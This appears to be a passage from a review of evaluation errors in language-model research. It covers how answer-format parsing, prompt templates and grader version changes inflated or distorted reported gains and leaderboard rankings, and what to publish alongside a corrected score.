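That subtraction uses scores from two different harnesses. In the LessWrong discussion *incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent llm*, a reader objected that a better harness might add 15 points to the trained model's score as well, which would leave the gain unchanged. Chandak and colleagues agreed that rescoring both models would be ideal, but said that, as far as they knew, the trained models from those papers hadn't been released. They asked researchers to publish every answer in future.

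Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, ran this comparison on other publicly available models. Lyu generated answers to multiple-choice questions from four pairs of models with about seven billion parameters, each pair made up of an original model and a version of it trained on mathematics. The average gain from training was 22.5 points when Lyu scored the outputs with answer readers copied from public code, but 4.0 points when Lyu scored the same outputs with a reader that accepted a clearly stated answer anywhere in the text. The original models usually wrote something like "The correct answer is B", while the trained ones more often put the letter in a box, which the public readers checked first.

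By this measure, 82% of the apparent gain came from the answer format. When language models read a sample of the answers instead, the figure was 77%. The figure was only 2% for a larger pair of models with 32 billion parameters, whose original model already used the box when asked. Lyu chose the prompts and used some of the readers on benchmarks they weren't written for, so the 82% doesn't apply to the gains the models' developers published.

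Rescoring can't fix a baseline score that is low because of the prompt. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B did much better on MATH-500 without the usual chat template, and that training with rewards mostly brought its score up to that level. Researchers still dispute why random rewards help at all. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) lists three competing explanations, including that the model had already seen the test problems.

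Published scores for trained models can also be wrong. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) reran trained models under standard conditions in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Eight of 14 published scores were higher than the new ones, one by almost 16 points, and six were lower. Some of these differences came from sampling settings and dataset versions rather than grading. Understated baselines also occur outside language model research. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) cites a review of 76 papers that claimed machine learning could solve certain equations faster than standard methods. Sixty of those papers understated the standard methods' performance.

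### What to publish with a correction

A corrected score needs a description of the scoring rule and the exact code version, because the same benchmark name can refer to different graders. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* applied newer τ²-bench criteria to 800 saved attempts at airline tasks. The verdict changed on 77 of them, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass, and two models swapped places. The release notes listed the change without a warning that old and new scores weren't comparable. The format of the saved results also needs a version number. Gilda and Gilda, who had to revise their format 13 times in five weeks, warn that an analysis script can otherwise combine incompatible results without raising an error.

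The old and new scores should appear together for every model. Chen did this for the τ-bench error, with 1,080 attempts per model:

| Model | Old score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% |

The average fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. The ranking also changed, which the average alone does not show. The first-placed model dropped to third, and the gap between the new top two is small enough to be due to chance.

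Counting the changes in each direction also helps, since a gain of five points could mean five new passes per 100 answers, or 20 new passes and 15 new fails. In Chen's case, 1,244 passes became fails and no fails became passes, as expected from an error that could only make an agent's work look better. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* lists gains and losses separately for each model and separates the effects of two fixes to the same scorer.

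Saved answers let other people check a correction. Chen couldn't rerun the models under the original conditions, but could replay their recorded actions on a clean database. All 33,402 responses from the simulated tools matched the originals exactly, which is good evidence that the replay was accurate. As well as the answers, Fetanat recommends keeping the judge's inputs and verdicts, the generation settings and a digital fingerprint of the model files. With those records, Fetanat might have been able to tell whether the broken code came from a damaged model file or from a change in how the model was run.
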